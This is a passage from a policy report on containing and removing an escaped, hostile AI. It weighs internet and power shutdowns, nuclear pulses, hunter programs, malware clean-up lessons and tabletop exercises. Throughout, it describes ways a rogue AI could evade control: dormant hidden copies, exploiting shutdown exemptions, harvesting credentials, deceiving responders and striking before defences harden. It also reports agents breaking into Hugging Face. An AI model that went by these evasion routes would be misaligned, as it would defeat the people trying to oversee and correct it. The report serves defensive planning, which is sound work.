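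| What the AI sends | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Large model (500 gigabytes) | 67 minutes | 4.6 days |
| Small model, such as Qwen3.6-27B (13.5 gigabytes) | 2 minutes | 3 hours |
| Message of 1,000 words (6 kilobytes) | Almost instant | Almost instant |

If every new copy of the large model had to arrive over the slow connection, the number of copies could double at most once in 4.6 days. Over five days it would roughly double, whereas at one doubling every 12 hours it would grow 1,024-fold. So Gruetzemacher seems right about large models, and a government might gain valuable time just by slowing its international connections.

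A three-hour transfer is hardly an obstacle for small models, because breaking into the next machine may take longer. Coordination needs even less capacity, since an AI that had already stored copies of itself around the world could start them all with a short message. Slow international links also do not stop machines in the same building from exchanging files at full speed over the local network.

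### National shutdowns in Egypt and Iran

No government could shut down the world's internet by itself, but many have shut it down within their own borders. A worldwide shutdown would in practice consist of many national ones, so these cases are the best evidence of how it might go.

Just after midnight on 28 January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's main internet providers went offline by withdrawing their routes one after another within about 15 minutes. One provider, which served the stock exchange, stayed online for another three days. Telephone lines still worked, so some Egyptians used old modems to dial providers abroad. Service returned on 2 February. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated the direct cost at 90 million dollars or more.

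Iran has shut down its internet repeatedly, including in 2019 and in June 2025, when Anonymous, Niere and colleagues were already measuring its censorship (*Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown*, 2026). On 8 January 2026, again during protests, it cut access in stages. Filter.Watch's *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026) records that routes for IPv6, the newer of the internet's two address systems, began to disappear at 15:12 Tehran time. Doug Madory, who analyses internet traffic at the monitoring company Kentik, saw overall traffic start falling steadily at about 20:00, and by 22:15 it was close to zero (*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*, 2026). The main cut therefore took a little over two hours, even though the government had shut down the internet before.

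Most of the older routes stayed in place, and the authorities discarded the data that arrived along them. Filter.Watch explains that withdrawing those routes would have prevented the authorities from giving internet access to selected people and organisations. Access granted this way also spreads to people who were not approved. Madory's *Internet and Airstrikes* found that a little approved traffic still flowed during the second shutdown of 2026, which began within hours of American and Israeli airstrikes on 28 February, and that the government was pursuing Iranians who shared their access. A plan for an AI emergency would need similar exceptions for hospitals and for the responders themselves. A rogue AI would look for those connections, and OpenAI's agents have already shown how easily an AI can find working credentials.

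Shutdowns can also leak because a government can block only the routes that run through equipment it controls. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026) found that some Iranian connections that seemed to have survived were reaching the internet through foreign providers, so their traffic never passed the point where the authorities were discarding data.

The study also suggests that common measurements could mislead anyone trying to verify a joint shutdown from abroad. Between 80% and 88% of Iran's address blocks remained in the world's routing tables throughout, so an observer who watched only those tables would have concluded that most of the country was online. A widely used count of reachable machines was equally misleading, rising to about 3.6 times its earlier level after each shutdown. Inspectors would have to send test traffic by several routes and compare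 the results.

The second shutdown lasted until 26 May. Well before it ended, Madory, in *Iran's Internet Blackout*, called it arguably the largest communication outage any government had ever ordered. Libya's 2011 shutdown lasted longer, nearly six months, but Iran has 15 times as many people as Libya had then. According to Dovhaniuk, in *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions*, the country was cut off for 2,093 hours, or 87 days, and losses exceeded 6 million dollars a day. At that rate the total would be more than 500 million dollars. The war was also causing losses, though, and nobody can separate them precisely from those caused by the shutdown.

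The Los Angeles Times article *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026) describes how the shutdown affected about 90 million people. Families lost touch during a war, and people who worked online lost their incomes. At times Tehran residents paid $7.50 per gigabyte, 100 times the usual price. When service returned, connectivity recovered to 86% of its earlier level, but traffic to only about 40%. Human rights activists believe the authorities also used the blackout to hide a crackdown on protesters, which is a good reason to be wary of any plan that gives governments a respectable excuse for another blackout.

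A shutdown aimed at an AI would be harder to carry out in most rich countries than in Iran. Nearly all of Iran's international internet traffic passes through two state-controlled gateways, whereas American and European networks cross borders in many places and belong to companies that could refuse or go to court.

Cutting a country off from the outside world leaves its machines connected to each other, so to separate copies of an AI the government would have to cut domestic links too, which would do more harm. Canada experienced a mild version in July 2022, when a faulty update at the telecommunications company Rogers disconnected more than 12 million customers for about a day. Debit payments failed across the country, and some people could not reach emergency services. Rogers' own engineers had trouble coordinating the repair because many of them used Rogers phones. Responders to a rogue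 AI would face the same difficulty, and Vermeer notes that they would have to remove the AI without using the internet. Gruetzemacher expects disruptions lasting days to cause severe shortages, because supply chains depend heavily on digital systems.

### Cutting the electricity

Every computer needs power, however it sends messages. Gruetzemacher lists the infrastructure an AI depends on, roughly from least to most harmful to shut down, and puts electricity last, after data centres, networks, robots and factories.

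A large data centre usually has its own high-voltage connection, so the grid company can disconnect it without cutting power to the surrounding town. But its batteries take over at once, and its diesel generators follow within a minute or so. The Uptime Institute, whose ratings much of the industry uses, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site for its higher grades, and many operators keep enough for two days or more. Some large AI sites also generate much of their own electricity from natural gas. But a company may decide that a training run doesn't need backup power, since it can restart the run from a saved file.

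Blacking out a whole region is therefore a poor way to stop a well-equipped data centre. Homes lose their lights immediately and water pressure may fail within hours, while the data centre keeps running until its generators run out of fuel. If it has two days of fuel and the AI's copies double every 12 hours, the AI could have 16 times as many copies by then, provided it found enough hardware. Officials would also have to stop the generators, or block fuel deliveries and wait. If they can send people into the building to stop the generators, those people can switch off the servers without a regional blackout.

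A regional power cut makes more sense when responders don't know which buildings matter. It would stop desktop computers, hidden clusters without generators, and smuggled chips that aren't on any list. Laptops and phones would keep running until their batteries ran out, and computers in a house with solar panels and a battery might keep running indefinitely.

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost almost all their grid power within seconds. Cloudflare saw internet traffic fall by about 80% in Spain and 90% in Portugal, but the drop took about five hours, as batteries ran out at phone masts and in homes. Some machines stayed online through the afternoon despite the nearly total blackout. Most customers had power again by the next morning, but several people died, including a family poisoned by fumes from a home generator.

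Texas is a closer comparison because its grid operator cut power on purpose. During a severe cold spell in February 2021, it ordered blackouts to keep the whole grid from collapsing, and more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost electricity, some for days. The cuts also hit equipment that supplied gas to power stations, which made the shortage worse. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm and its effects, most from cold. Nobody knows how many of these people would have lived if the power had stayed on, but the cuts had consequences that officials did not foresee.

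A longer and wider blackout would be much worse than either. It would cut off food, water and medical care, and it could also cause nuclear accidents, because nuclear power stations need electricity to cool their fuel long after the reactors shut down. At Fukushima in 2011, three reactors melted down after a tsunami knocked out their backup power. Nobody could order a blackout of the whole world, which has many separate grids and countless private generators. A coalition could black out its own members, but an AI with copies anywhere else would lose only part of its hardware, and the coalition's people would be far less able to respond.

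### A nuclear pulse

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can induce damaging voltages in wires and electronics over a wide area. Vermeer considers it because it is one of the few things that a single country could do quickly to electronics all over the world. He concludes that it would be a workable response to a rogue AI only if four assumptions all held:

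1. The pulse would damage enough of the electronics on the ground.
2. Enough suitable weapons would be available, with the means to deliver them.
3. The pulse would harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to survive and fight back.
4. Other nuclear powers would not retaliate.

The damage to electronics is very uncertain. At its strongest, the field reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, which would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna and could destroy small components connected to it. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, so the same antenna inside would pick up about 50 volts. Many large data centres are built much like this. Modern devices also have some protection against static electricity, which would help, but nobody can predict how much.

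The main experience with real pulses is more than sixty years old. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon in space about 1,450 kilometres from Hawaii, and the pulse put out some 300 street lights there. Today's electronics are more delicate, and the field over Hawaii was well below the maximum, so the test is little guide to how much damage a pulse would do now. Vermeer thinks only another real pulse could answer that question.

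The number of weapons is easier to estimate. Each detonation would produce a strong field, meaning more than three quarters of the maximum, over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. To cover a tenth of it would take

15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 detonations.

The United States has around 1,700 deployed strategic warheads, so it could in principle supply 150, though whether they are suitable and how to deliver them are separate problems. The detonations would have to be spaced out because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one. Covering a tenth of the land would help only if the AI were confined to that tenth, and covering all of it would take about 1,500 detonations.

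The idea's greatest weakness seems to be that it could harm people more than the AI. Long wires pick up more of the pulse than short ones, and the slower part of the pulse can do catastrophic damage to power lines. The electricity grid, on which billions of people depend, is therefore the equipment most at risk. An unplugged storage drive in a metal cabinet, which can hold an AI's weights, is among the equipment least at risk. Vermeer points out that an AI with shielded robots or backups might recover while people had lost their computers, telephones and power. Satellites could also be at risk, since radiation from the 1962 test damaged about a third of those then in low orbit.

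Cutting power might still harm an AI more than people if the AI depended entirely on the public grid. But a superintelligence would be unlikely to leave itself that dependent, and officials would need to be sure that it had before they acted.

Vermeer concludes that all four assumptions are extremely unlikely to hold at once, and that a nuclear pulse may not be a workable option at all. If anything, this seems too generous to the idea, because the danger that rivals would mistake the detonations for a nuclear attack and retaliate is reason enough to reject it.

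Military experts have also considered using the pulse against AI-enabled drones. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) describes a workshop that the Atlantic Council and the office of NATO's chief scientist held in Washington on how adversaries might counter military AI. Participants imagined a drone swarm attacking the Baltic region and ranked seven possible responses. They favoured diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming the drones' signals, followed by physical strikes, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons. They judged a nuclear weapon designed for its pulse to be the least probable response and the most likely to escalate the conflict, and agreed that using one over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

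These experts were discussing an enemy state's drones, which are much less dangerous than a hostile superintelligence and are controlled by a government that can negotiate. People facing extinction might accept risks that the workshop rejected, but most of the objections would still apply. Participants worried about breaking the taboo on nuclear use, encouraging other countries to acquire such weapons and setting a precedent. Kunertova also reports that some experts, in Russia and elsewhere, already regard a nuclear pulse as a form of electronic warfare exempt from the usual nuclear restraints. Any government that included one in its plan for AI emergencies would support that view, even if no emergency ever came.

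### What would be left running

The measures differ a good deal in what they would slow down and what would escape them.

| Measure | What it could slow | What would probably continue |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing routes | Copying and contact between distant networks | Traffic on local and private networks |
| Shutting down the root name servers | People's use of the internet, after about a day | Programs that use numerical addresses |
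| Disconnecting exchanges and cables | Copying of large models between continents | Short messages and copying of small models |
| Cutting regional power | Machines without backup power | Data centres with generators, battery-powered devices |
| Nuclear pulse | Whatever depends on the electricity grid | Shielded, unplugged or distant equipment |

Vermeer suggests using several measures in layers, since an AI that evades one may not evade them all. Cutting the network as well as the power limits the harm that an AI in a data centre running on generators can do elsewhere while the fuel runs down. But the two cuts together also do more harm to people than either alone, and without phones, nobody can tell the engineers which data centres they have to visit.

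Cutting networks or power is easiest to defend when the cut is limited and prepared beforehand. Governments could agree to slow or block internet traffic between certain countries for a few days, with tested exceptions for emergency services. This could delay the spread of a large model, and people would survive the disruption. A regional power cut lasting hours might be justified if responders had good evidence that copies were running there on machines they couldn't find. It's hard to describe a realistic situation that would justify a nuclear electromagnetic pulse.

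None of these measures deletes the stored weights. When the electricity and the network come back, any copy that nobody has found can start again.

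## Removing a contained AI and restoring services

Gruetzemacher warns that if responders lift the restrictions on a contained AI before they have removed it, they return to where they were before containment. They could even be worse off, because the AI may have learned from its failed attempt, hospitals will have burned much of their generator fuel, and the public may refuse a second shutdown.

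After an accident, responders may only need to disable whatever let the systems trigger each other, such as the message board OpenAI's agents shared. A hostile system is much harder to remove because copies may remain hidden on machines that nobody has checked or that the AI prepared in advance. Other copies may still be running inside the contained area, where they could try to deceive or persuade the people sent to remove them.

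Every day spent removing the AI adds to the damage from the shutdown. Gruetzemacher therefore thinks recovery can begin once the AI is contained but not yet removed, for instance by restoring power while the networks stay off. If responders have cut only the power, they should disconnect the networks before turning the power back on.

### Rebuilding, restricting and replacing machines

The usual remedy for a compromised computer is to erase it and reinstall everything from copies known to be clean. After the NotPetya malware hit the shipping company Maersk in 2017, its staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in about ten days. The only intact copy of the records that controlled access to the network survived by luck, because a power cut had taken the office in Ghana that held it offline. Ireland's health service took about four months to restore all its servers and nearly all its applications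 after criminals encrypted its computers in May 2021, even though the criminals handed over the key within a week.

Restoring a whole country or the whole world would take much longer. The world has more than a billion Windows computers. If a technician can rebuild 20 a day, half a million technicians would need 100 working days to rebuild a billion. Phones, routers and factory controllers would take more time.

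Far fewer machines can run a large model. The 42 million H100-equivalents projected for September 2026 would fill about 5 million servers with eight chips each. At the same pace, 10,000 technicians could rebuild them in less than a month. This would deprive a large model of most of the places where it could restart, though it wouldn't remove weights stored elsewhere and would do little against small models.

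Rebuilt machines could first start in a restricted "safe mode", which Gruetzemacher recommends for all systems after an incident. He suggests that AI data centres may need a version designed for loss of control. Such a mode might allow diagnostic programs to run but block outside connections and large AI workloads. It has to depend on something the AI can't alter, because malware can disable safe modes, as one version of the Conficker worm did in Windows.

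Sometimes reinstalling software isn't enough, and the hardware has to be replaced. In June 2023 the security company Barracuda told customers to replace email security devices that hackers had broken into, even if they had already installed the patch. Replacing the world's AI chips would take more than a year. If sales kept growing at the rate given earlier, manufacturers were shipping about 9 million H100-equivalents a quarter by September 2026. The factories would also need clean computers to keep working.

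Governments could also leave the networks off indefinitely. Gruetzemacher calls this a surefire way to neutralise the threat, but adds that the AI would probably stay quiet and people would be tempted to reconnect. This is permanent containment, so it works only as long as people keep the networks off. He expects governments to replace whole networks only if the damage had already come close to threatening human survival.

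### Using AI against the rogue AI

Vermeer examines two kinds of AI tool that could pursue a rogue AI from machine to machine, though neither exists. The first, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up their processing power on useless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. It would have to break into machines, stay there, and modify itself fast enough to compete. Vermeer doubts it could hold out against a sufficiently capable AI, which might eradicate it. He would ideally include a kill switch so that people could remove the vermin afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

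The second, "hunter/killer AI", would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would need to be capable enough to win while remaining under human control, and Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible. A hunter that has to obey limits may lose to an opponent that has none, but without limits it could become a second rogue AI. It would have one important advantage: its operators could give it entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have to rely on hijacked machines for computing power.

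Vermeer thinks programs that hunt a hostile AI are more likely to work than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown, though he calls them highly speculative. He suggests releasing them first, then cutting the network to limit what remains of the AI. Gruetzemacher would contain the AI before hunting it, because the programs don't immediately cut it off from anything it needs. Containing it first seems safer, but a program can't travel across a network that is switched off. Technicians would have to carry it to each site, and for a single computer they might as well reinstall the software. Hunting programs would be most useful inside a large data centre that responders have isolated from the outside but left running internally.

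Releasing one program to remove another has a small precedent. In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that deleted the Blaster worm from Windows computers and installed Microsoft's patch. Although Welchia was a simple program apparently meant to help, it generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks at Air Canada and the US Navy. Its author probably didn't intend this harm.

### How Conficker outlived the campaign against it

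Conficker is the best-documented case of a worldwide campaign that contained a self-spreading program without removing it. The worm appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft patched the Windows flaw it used. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how infected machines generated 250 new domain names every day and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author had to register only one of those names to control the machines.

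Researchers worked out how the worm generated domain names. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that manage domain names then registered or blocked them before the worm's author could use them. The author responded with a version that would generate 50,000 names a day from 1 April 2009, under more than 100 national and other domains. The defenders had less than three weeks to arrange cooperation with over 100 countries, and they largely succeeded. But nearly a million machines had already received the new version, which could also pass updates directly from one machine to another.

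This kept the worm's author from using most of the infected machines but didn't clean them. A year after the worm appeared, 5 to 13 million computers still carried its earlier versions. The working group called clean-up its biggest failure, although some members doubted that complete removal had ever been realistic.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tracked the infections in 62 countries until September 2014. In a typical country, infections peaked only around the end of 2010, almost two years after the defenders had organised, because the worm kept spreading without orders. Infections then fell by about 37% a year. After six years, nearly a million machines worldwide were still infected.

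A steady decline of this kind follows the formula

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × e^(−0.468*t*),

where *N*₀ is the number at the peak and *t* is the time in years. Removing 99% of the infections takes ln(100) / 0.468 ≈ 10 years. Going from 5 million infected machines to one would take about 33 years.

National centres in Germany, Japan, Australia and several other countries helped internet providers notify and assist customers, but Asghari and colleagues found that the centres had no visible effect on how fast infections declined. In many countries the worm disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, which suggests that its victims replaced their computers less often than other people did. Two North American providers reported that some customers ignored repeated warnings and that others' computers were soon reinfected. Finland, which had organised notification and clean-up since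 2005, had consistently low infection rates, so preparing years ahead may help more than opening a centre after the outbreak.

The worm was still spreading in 2017, when the security company Trend Micro counted more than 2.5 million infections, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old*. That is a total for the year, so it doesn't mean that the number of infected machines had risen since 2014.

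Clean-up may be faster in an AI emergency than it was for Conficker. Conficker's author had abandoned it, so providers and owners had little reason to hurry. A government facing a hostile AI could disconnect every machine whose owner had not cleaned it.

In other respects Conficker was easy to fight. It changed only when its author released a new version, which happened four times in about five months and then stopped. A patch was available before the outbreak, and researchers could recognise infected machines by the domain names they tried to contact. A capable AI could change its behaviour whenever responders learned to recognise it, and might not contact any outside machine. Responders could also tolerate a few thousand machines still infected with Conficker, whereas one leftover copy of a hostile superintelligence could become about 1,000 in five days if copies doubled every 12 hours.

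### Newer tools, similar leftovers

Police and security companies can now sometimes delete malware remotely. The Justice Department reports that an operation ending in January 2025 removed the Chinese spying program PlugX from about 4,258 American computers under court warrants. Courthouse News explains that this worked because French police had taken over the server that controlled PlugX, and the program responded to a command to delete itself. A hostile AI would be unlikely to have a self-delete command that its opponents could use.

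Removal worked less well against Mozi, which hijacks routers and other household devices and has no central server. In late 2023 someone, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out a program that removed Mozi and took its place. Nearly two years later, *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still found about 12,500 infected devices a day, not far below the roughly 17,000 another team measured in 2022. The surviving devices kept infecting others through old, unpatched flaws.

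On 31 August 2026 an international operation isolated the machines infected by Sality, which had been spreading since 2003. Sality controlled up to a million machines at its peak, according to CircleID, and CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* reports that its operator could recently reach more than 15,000. European police had been working on the case since 2017, according to CyberScoop, and internet providers still had to help find and clean the isolated machines. Criminals also control many other machines, including more than three million devices that the Justice Department counted in one group of criminal networks in March 2026.

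### What could justify declaring a system clean

A lack of network traffic is poor evidence that an AI has been removed, because a dormant copy produces none, and an AI that knows people are watching has good reason to stay dormant. Health officials face a similar problem after an Ebola outbreak. They declare it over after 42 days without a new case, which is twice the longest time the virus normally takes to cause symptoms. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on how long an AI would wait.

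Inspecting a sample of machines gives firmer but limited evidence. If inspectors check *n* machines at random and find no infection, they can be 95% confident that the infected share is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean machines the limit is 0.03%, or 30,000 infected machines in a country with 100 million. If only one machine is infected, inspectors would have to check 95 million of the 100 million to have a 95% chance of finding it. These figures assume that an inspection never misses a copy of the AI. If inspections miss half the copies, the limit of 30,000 becomes 60,000.

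Nobody could honestly declare a whole country clean on this basis. Responders could make the claim for particular systems, such as the computers of one waterworks, if they had rebuilt every machine from offline copies made before the incident, replaced all passwords and keys, and had a second team check the work. They would also have to keep those systems isolated from machines that had not been rebuilt. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, noted that several organisations had removed Conficker from computers and then found them infected again after a restart.

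Networks could then return in stages, with a pause after each to look for renewed activity. A week's pause would probably expose an AI that started copying itself immediately, but not one that waited for the last stage. Governments would therefore need to keep the staff, fuel and legal authority for another shutdown until well after the last network was back.

At some point more checking does more harm than good. Let *c* be the cost of another day of shutdown, *L* the loss if the AI returns, and *r* the amount by which another day of checks reduces the chance that it will. Another day is worthwhile, on average, if

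*r* × *L* > *c*.

With an invented daily cost of 100 billion dollars and the 100-trillion-dollar loss used earlier, *r* must be more than 0.1 percentage points. It would easily exceed that in the first days of checking, but might not later, since checkers tend to find less each day. The daily cost also rises as food, fuel and medicine run out, which is a reason to restore those supplies first.

### What the shutdown itself would cost

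On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update for 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and Delta alone estimated its losses at about $500 million. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they studied, some in systems for patient records and medical images.

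Many of the crashed machines needed manual repair, as machines would after an AI emergency. Even so, about 97% of CrowdStrike's affected software was running again within a week.

Later failures involved shared internet services. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted banks, shops and messaging services for about 15 hours. The outage tracker Downdetector received more than 17 million reports, and risk analysts at CyberCube estimated insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million. On 18 November, a faulty file at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, took ChatGPT, X and many other services offline, most of them for around three hours.

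Fewer than 1% of Windows devices failed in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, causing 5.4 billion dollars in losses. If losses grew in proportion to the number of machines, a failure of all Windows devices might cause 540 billion. That could be too high, because CrowdStrike's customers include an unusual number of airlines, banks and hospitals. But the estimate leaves out smaller companies and most of the world, and losses probably grow much faster than the number of machines. In 2024 technicians could look up the repair online and phone their colleagues, and hospitals could send patients elsewhere. In a general shutdown there might be no working hospital to send them to. The outages are good evidence of which services fail first, but not of how many people would die in a shutdown lasting weeks.

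Some companies have shut down their own systems to contain an attack, which is closer to what governments would do. In May 2021 criminals broke into the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company closed the pipeline as a precaution. It stayed shut for about six days, and thousands of petrol stations ran dry, partly because drivers rushed to fill up. In June 2025 the food distributor United Natural Foods took its systems offline after finding an intruder. Shelves emptied at Whole Foods and other shops, and the company expected to lose $350 million to $400 million in sales.

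Water supplies can be more robust, at least while there is electricity. The treatment plant in Arkansas City, Kansas, switched to manual operation after a cyberattack in September 2024 and kept supplying safe water. But a plant still needs chemical deliveries, and its supplier needs a way to take orders and get paid.

The harm from losing AI itself is harder to measure. When Anthropic's two newest models went offline for 18 days in June 2026, customers could switch to other models, so the outage is weak evidence of what losing all models would do. Security executives told ITPro that small companies are the most exposed, because they are more likely to depend on a single model. They advise companies to list where they use AI and arrange an alternative provider. This is sensible for a shutdown aimed at one developer, but a second provider is useless if governments close the data centres. A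 company would then need staff who can still do the work themselves, and the longer it has relied on AI, the fewer of them it will have.

### Preparing to live through a shutdown

Manual controls are among the most useful preparations. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. A utility can do this only if it still has manual switches and enough staff who know how to use them. Gruetzemacher would also require two people to authorise a restart of large power systems in person, so that an AI could not order one remotely.

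The engineers also need a way to talk to each other. Power companies, hospitals and water suppliers should have radios or private lines with their own electricity supply, along with printed maps and contact lists. For payments, authorities in several European countries advise households to keep some cash, typically 70 to 100 euros per person, enough for about three days.

Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He says no country has acted on that research. Finland and Switzerland store several months' supply of some staple foods, for reasons that predate it, but stored grain is of little use without fuel for mills and lorries. Medicines and winter heating need similar plans, and he doubts that US plans would work in a nationwide crisis.

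Most of this preparation would be useful even if no AI ever escaped. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of economic life. A country that adopts AI later but recovers better from accidents could then overtake one that adopted it first. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences able to stop a hostile superintelligence would also work against criminals, rogue states or a company that used one to seize power.

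Gruetzemacher would count a recovery as inadequate if it restored the infrastructure but concentrated power or closed off future choices. For example, a government might get the networks running quickly by handing them all to one company, and then be unable to shut down that company's systems in the next emergency.

### Would resilience make leaders act, or deter an AI?

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (RAND, 2026), Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States prepare to withstand attacks that use AI instead of relying on winning the race to build it. Under their "rideout" strategy, the country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The idea comes from the Cold War, when a country that could survive a first strike gave its enemy less reason to launch one.

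Their strategy is meant to deter governments, whereas Gruetzemacher hopes that resilience will deter a rogue AI by making leaders more willing to order a drastic shutdown.

The claim about leaders fits the earlier calculation, in which reserves made an expensive measure easier to justify. Wildfires also provide some evidence for the claim. Californian utilities cut the power in dangerous winds so that their lines can't start fires, but Hawaii's main utility had no such programme when fire destroyed Lahaina in August 2023 and killed 102 people. Its chief executive later explained that cutting the power could have harmed people who relied on medical equipment and stopped the pumps that supplied water. Backup power for the patients and pumps would have removed much of that objection, although the utility might still have hesitated for other reasons.

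Leaders can also become too ready to order a shutdown. Iran built a domestic network that can keep banks and local services running while the government blocks the outside internet. This network made it easier to sustain the week-long shutdown of 2019, which the government used to isolate protesters. Keeping services running makes both justified and abusive shutdowns less disruptive, so it increases the need for legal limits on who can order one.

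The claim about deterrence is much weaker, because it assumes that an AI would consider how well people could cope with a shutdown. There is no sign the agents that attacked Hugging Face considered this. No experiment has shown that better food reserves or manual switches make an AI less likely to resist control.

Preparation might encourage an early attack. Suppose an AI estimates that it has a 30% chance of taking over now, but only a 10% chance once governments have hardened their infrastructure. It would have a reason to act before they finish, unless it expected its own abilities to grow faster than the defences. Governments can reduce this danger by starting with the measures that take effect soonest, such as fuel reserves and manual controls.

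## What exercises on AI emergencies have found

Several hundred officials and experts have tried to handle an AI emergency in a tabletop exercise, a discussion in which players decide how they would respond to a scenario revealed in stages. The organisers usually write an after-action report on what the players did and what they lacked. RAND, which runs the largest series, had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios by October 2025, according to Rich Girven, one of its researchers. He says the aim is to prepare for emergencies rather than predict them.

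Few of these exercises involve an AI that nobody controls. In most of them, criminals or a hostile state misuse AI, so the results apply only partly to a hostile superintelligence.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency

The published exercise closest to this report's subject is Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*). Players acted as members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Each two-hour session had two turns.

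In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power plants. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through digital systems around the world, and are taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

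Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and most of the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. All 11 players in the fourth run were officials, while the 12 in the third run included one official and nine junior analysts.

### Whom the players blamed

The players' advice in the first turn depended on who they thought had attacked. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to stop China from moving against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. They saw that a government could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time.

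They therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps may be the most useful result of the four runs, because a government could take them on the first day. Hugging Face did something similar in July 2026, when it rebuilt machines and replaced stolen credentials before it knew whose agents had broken in.

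Players also worried about further attacks. The less they knew about what might come next, the more they favoured aggressive or preventive measures, even disruptive ones. A real committee might well react the same way, which would make a needless shutdown more likely.

The players did not have to identify the rogue AI, because the organisers told them at the start of the second turn. A real committee might wait much longer or get the wrong answer. A week is also a long delay if the AI is copying itself.

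### What the players couldn't do

All four groups wanted to shut down machines that the attacker might be using, but questioned whether the US government could do it on a large scale. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or what to unplug first, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors. They would also have needed help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad. Some players wanted physical shutdown switches inside robots and vehicles, since a compromised machine might ignore an instruction sent by software. Two groups discussed the risks these switches would pose to security and civil rights.

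The players also lacked a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model, and many noted that most people with those skills work for private companies. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing, like the one the two governments have since announced. Only one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would need to organise any of this.

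Every group wanted to strike back at the AI, but nobody knew how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on what civilians should do. Some players thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others replied that a frightened public could wreck equipment needed for the response.

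Many players concluded that an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second turn. Their conclusion is weak evidence about real emergencies, because the organisers had decided that the AI would spread worldwide before anyone recognised it. The organisers could have learned more about the value of a plan by starting the story a day after the escape.

### Three European cabinets and an open-weight model

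In 2026 RAND's European branch, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila published the results of three exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals used a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

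The government in the story had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. This gave ministers some leverage in the first turn to press the company to restrict access to the model or tighten its safeguards. But they would then be admitting that they had supervised the company badly, and they would damage what they regarded as a national asset.

In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Criminals could switch to this model, which no company could withdraw, so restricting FlowGPT or threatening to cut its developer's public funding would no longer stop them. The ministers could still protect likely targets, for instance by simulating attacks on critical systems to find weaknesses.

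The officials had no agreed threshold for when a growing number of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis. They spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it, and afterwards they wanted governments to agree on triggers in advance. They also had no overview of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they couldn't decide what to protect first.

International cooperation was necessary because the models and the attacks crossed borders, but negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. Players wanted agreements that governments could activate quickly. They debated whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, perhaps even with potential adversaries.

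The ministers also depended on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. Players suggested that governments use public funding and contracts to obtain better information before a crisis. They thought specific advice to the organisations most at risk would be more useful than a general public warning or silence.

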